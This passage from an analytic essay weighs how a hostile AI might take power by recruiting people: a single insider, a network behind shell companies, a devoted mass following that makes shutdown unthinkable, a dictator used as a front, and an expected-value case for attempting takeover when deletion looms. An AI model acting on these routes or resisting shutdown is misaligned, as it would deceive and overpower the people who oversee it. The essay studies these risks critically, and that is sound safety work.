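| A mass following | Votes, and resistance to a shutdown | Holding people's loyalty for years against rivals |
| A front person in power | Authority over an army, a budget or a company | Winning that person over and keeping them loyal |

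All of these plans would also rely on people whom the AI never recruits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that until robots are as dexterous and common as humans, a rogue AI would depend on human industry for energy and hardware. Power-station staff would keep the AI running by doing their normal jobs. If the AI killed them before it had replacements, it would soon stop running.

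### One person

In Yudkowsky's laboratory scenario, one recruit is enough because the AI has already designed a technology that works almost at once. Sceptics doubt that intelligence alone could achieve this. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from first design to large-scale production. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, even though engineers already know how to build them. A new kind of machine would probably take many experiments, and simulations could replace only some of them.

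Defenders of the scenario reply that a far more intelligent designer would need fewer experiments. They compare it to expert players who finish a video game much faster than good players do. The AI would also need this to be true of only one technology, and it could choose from several fields. But the comparison partly supports the sceptics, because those expert players usually got fast by playing the same game hundreds of times.

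An AI might instead need one insider, either to release it from confinement, as in Yudkowsky's text-chat games, or to give it access to something such as a factory. Developers now often give AI agents internet access, so an AI has less need for someone to release it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a scenario in which AI systems design new weapons and use hacking or persuasion to gain access to factories that could make them. Persuading a factory manager would help little if the AI had no weapon design.

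Making people harder to fool would do little to stop an AI that needed only one willing helper. Controlling the equipment and materials the helper needed would be more useful.

### A small network

An AI with more ordinary abilities would need people to rent its buildings, sign its contracts and run its errands. Karnofsky imagines AIs setting up a headquarters on human-owned property, where they could run servers, do research and eventually build robots. AIs elsewhere would mostly behave well, so companies would keep installing more of them. Once the headquarters had enough weapons or human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with some small countries. Governments might also be unsure how serious the threat was.

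Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered obstacles to such plans in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). An AI could hide behind a shell company or pose as a human, but research and manufacturing can require large premises that people would notice. How much money it could get would depend on its starting position, its abilities and its competitors. Carlsmith adds that an AI could outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best organisations, which would have AI systems of their own.

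Critics add that governments could put the same pressure on an AI as on anybody else. They could freeze its accounts and blockade or sanction any territory it openly controlled. An AI would find it hard to become as powerful as Vladimir Putin, and even he struggles to get his way in neighbouring countries. This argument is strong if the AI has declared itself, but weaker if its property is held in the names of forty unconnected people, because a government has to know which accounts to freeze.

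The network would also have to be reliable. Suppose a plan has ten essential jobs, and each recruit has a 95% chance of doing theirs properly. With one person per job, all ten jobs get done only 60% of the time. With two people per job, either of whom is enough, the figure rises to 98%, but now twenty people could expose the plan. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, the spare recruits raise the overall chance of success from 54% to 80%. If each has a 5% chance, the plan succeeds roughly 35% of the time with or without the spares.

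Recruits who were fond of the AI might be more reliable. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines several talented people becoming attached to a likeable AI, which needn't be very clever, and trusting one another because they all trust it. They might introduce it to a politician who dislikes computers, or discredit people who want to restrict it. The commenter thinks five people with different skills could achieve a lot this way, but has the impression that young professionals in useful fields, such as engineering and security, seldom become attached to chatbots. If that is right, the people most willing to help the AI would often have the least useful skills.

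### A mass following

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes an AI that would need a great many people. It can plan for years and is very good at influencing the public. But it can run only in a few large data centres, and it would risk being shut down if it tried to seize weapons or factories. Its safest strategy is to become so popular that shutting it down is unthinkable. Its followers' main job is to protect it until it can take physical control by other means.

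People would join the movement for different reasons. Devoted followers would treat the AI almost as a god. Others would see the religious language as a metaphor for a prosperous partnership, and the most cynical would join because they expected the AI to win anyway. *AI Deception* (2023) lists AI companions, AI-led religions and media campaigns among the ways an AI could gain this kind of influence.

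The "memetic cocoon" scenario's author is very uncertain about it and lists several conditions it depends on. AI progress would have to stall for a long time at a point where systems could sway the public but not seize power directly. One AI would also have to be far ahead of the others, since otherwise a rival might take a faster route first. The author rates the current dominance of any one AI at only 2 out of 10. The leading AI's developer would also have to tolerate the manipulation, perhaps because it was profitable.

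Users have already tried to save an AI model they liked. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again the following February. There is no sign that the model organised the protests. Its supporters were a small share of ChatGPT's users, but they delayed its removal by about six months. A delay like that might be enough for a hostile AI that needed only a little more time.

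### A front person

An AI with the help of one powerful person might not need to recruit many others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of a dictator who helps an AI in return for technological or political advantages. In a strict hierarchy, the AI has to influence only the leader, who can give orders to everyone else. The officials and soldiers who obeyed would be unwitting agents, even if the leader knew he was helping an AI.

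A leader who refused would have learned part of the plan. The same paper suggests the AI could reduce this risk by building trust first, or by nudging a leader towards its preferred option when the leader was already choosing between two. Such a nudge would reveal almost nothing, but it would limit the AI to options the leader was already considering.

A front person could supply the personal presence that Napoleon had and an AI lacks. Critics object that the followers would then be loyal to that person, who could turn against the AI. Bribes and threats might keep the front person obedient, but the most successful leaders in history did not win support mainly by those means.

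The usual reply is that history has many examples of people without a title controlling those who had one. Some of these arrangements lasted, though in others the title-holder rebelled. A front person could also come to depend on the AI. A president who relied on it for speeches, strategy and knowledge of her rivals would find it hard to manage alone, though she might still be able to have it switched off.

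Some people might follow an AI openly. The Google engineer who thought his company's chatbot was sentient perhaps would have. But the persuasion trials are a poor guide to whether people would stay loyal to an AI when it became dangerous.

### What dictators prove

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a debate about whether society would resist an AI that sought power. The author's opponent argued that people, unlike software, notice strange events and adapt to them. The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took power anyway. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. An AI that put such a dictator in charge of a country could have him order the building of the machines it needed to stop depending on humans.

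The AI could back many candidates and give more help to those who made progress, so it would not have to pick the right person at the start. The essay accepts that most people with such ambitions fail, but argues that dictators were not just lucky, because they were unusually explicit about wanting power and worked hard to get it. Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years in advance.

This argument is open to survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only those who succeeded. Suppose an ordinary politician has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a dictator, and a ruthlessly ambitious one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Ruthless ambition would then be far more common among dictators than among politicians in general, but 999 out of 1,000 ruthless politicians would still fail to become dictators.

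An AI that backed 100 such people without improving their chances would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one succeed. For a 50% chance, it would have to back nearly 700, or only 14 if its help raised each candidate's chance to 1 in 20. We can't use the careers of past dictators to estimate how much an AI's help would raise those chances, because none of them had it. Each candidate's chances also depend on the other candidates. Two in the same country would want the same job, and one who found out that his secret adviser was also helping his rival might make it public.

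Lenin also depended on timing, and failed for years until the First World War gave him an opportunity. The essay argues that an AI could also wait for a crisis or help cause one, and that mass unemployment from AI might be such a crisis. But an AI can wait only if its developer keeps running it, and companies often replace their models within a year or two. A crisis would also create opportunities for ambitious people whom the AI did not control.

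A hostile AI would also face other opponents. Carlsmith expects a world with such capable AI to have much better defences, some of them run by AI systems that do what people want. Other hostile AIs might compete with it. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that if everyone had access to very persuasive AI, more people would compete for power and each would end up with less.

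Rival AIs might not be able to stop a hostile one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a single AI could choose an attack that is hard to defend against, such as an engineered virus, for which testing and manufacturing a vaccine could take months or years even with help from friendly AIs. AIs with different goals might also cooperate if they could all gain at humans' expense.

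Dictators have shown that a person can take over a country largely by winning other people's cooperation, though most also used violence and took power where institutions were already weak. Their history is much weaker evidence that anyone could reliably choose the winner beforehand or control him afterward.

### Power without robots

Another commenter on the essay asks what a very persuasive AI would gain from power if it still needed humans to run civilisation, and says it might be no different from a chief executive who persuades everybody to live by his values. Someone suggests in reply that the AI would convince people that the alignment problem had been solved, speed up the production of robots that could run everything, and take over once it no longer needed human workers. They add that events would look much the same at first if researchers really had solved the problem.

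The reply answers the objection only if robots can replace people fairly soon. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said he expected superintelligent systems to create a robot economy within months by converting car factories, much as countries converted factories in wartime. Unskilled human workers, coached through the job, might be an intermediate step. Even millions of these workers would need no special persuasion, because building robots would be legal, paid work. If the change took decades, the AI would have to keep many people cooperating throughout, and any large group of them could stop it by refusing to work.

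The AI's goals in the meantime might not look suspicious. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that more data centres, less regulation of AI and more advances in robotics would help an AI gain power. Many companies already want these things for commercial reasons, so a lobbyist who argued for a new data centre on an AI's behalf would attract much less attention than a courier with an odd package.

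An AI could also benefit from power without replacing anyone. If it mainly wanted to stay switched on or to have more computers, a human government could provide either. So the commenter's objection is stronger against scenarios in which the AI kills everyone than against those in which it takes control and leaves people working.

### Would the attempt be worth it?

In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that the classic arguments for AI risk assume that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If takeover is hard, an AI with hostile goals might decide not to try. Its decision would depend on its chance of success, how much it would value success, how bad failure would be, how much it disliked the acts required, and how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful alternative.

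Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and its peaceful alternative at 60. Leaving aside any dislike of the acts required, it should try only if its chance of success is above 60%. The network with ten jobs and no spare recruits has a slightly lower chance than that, even if nobody reveals it. But if the AI expects its developer to delete it next week, the peaceful alternative might be worth only 5, so the AI might try a plan with a 6% chance of success that it would otherwise reject.

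An AI's dislike of certain acts would matter more if the AI had few routes to power. An AI trained never to lie could not run a network of false companies, but it might still find helpers on a site such as RentAHuman, where many people don't ask who is hiring them. Cooperating with other AIs would increase the chance of success, but each AI would probably get a smaller share of the power, so takeover would be less attractive.

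*The bullseye framework* argues that an AI that attacked too early would lose, and that people would respond by monitoring AI systems more closely and regulating them. Carlsmith thinks such failed attacks could help a great deal, but he doubts they would always be enough. More capable systems are better at judging which acts people will detect, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grew. People may also fail to act on the warnings they do get, as governments have known about climate change for decades without solving it.

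### Handing over power willingly

An AI might not need to recruit anybody if people gave it power because it was useful. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, make money and win elections for whoever rewards them. They don't care about people, and would seize power if that got them more food and entertainment. Carlsmith thinks some people would use the chimpanzees despite the danger, and that those who refused would lose business, elections or wars to those who used them.

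People would then connect the chimpanzees to more and more of the world, and eventually one of those connections would give the chimpanzees a chance to take control. The same could happen with AI systems that behaved well in every test. They would gain influence mostly by providing things people wanted, and at first nobody would have to be deceived about what they were doing. Employees would take instructions from an AI because that was their job, so the AI would no longer need a false company to hire someone like Dana.

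The "memetic cocoon" scenario already rates an immediate shutdown of AI in its current form as 8 out of 10 for unthinkability, although no movement devoted to a particular AI has had much influence. That score is one person's impression, but it suggests that commercial dependence could protect an AI better than devoted followers would. Even a well-meaning AI could do lasting harm if people relied on it for moral or political decisions, since they might have no good way to check its advice.

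The most plausible route is that people willingly hand decisions over to AI systems, because each step would seem sensible to whoever took it. But people sometimes give up useful technology. Carlsmith points out that accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that ethical objections have largely prevented human cloning. A few serious failures might make people take decisions back from AI systems too, if they still had the skills to make them.

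### Forecasts

Forecasts of an AI takeover usually combine all the ways it could happen into one probability. Carlsmith originally estimated a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and later raised this to more than 10%, according to *Power Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report. He multiplied the probabilities of several steps to get his estimate, but no step separates persuasion from hacking, new weapons or people willingly handing over control.

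Kokotajlo's 5% estimate from 2020 is more specifically about persuasion, but most of the harm he had in mind came from people using persuasion tools on one another. Neither is an estimate of the probability that a hostile AI would take power mainly by recruiting people, and there is no well-known survey of experts on that question.
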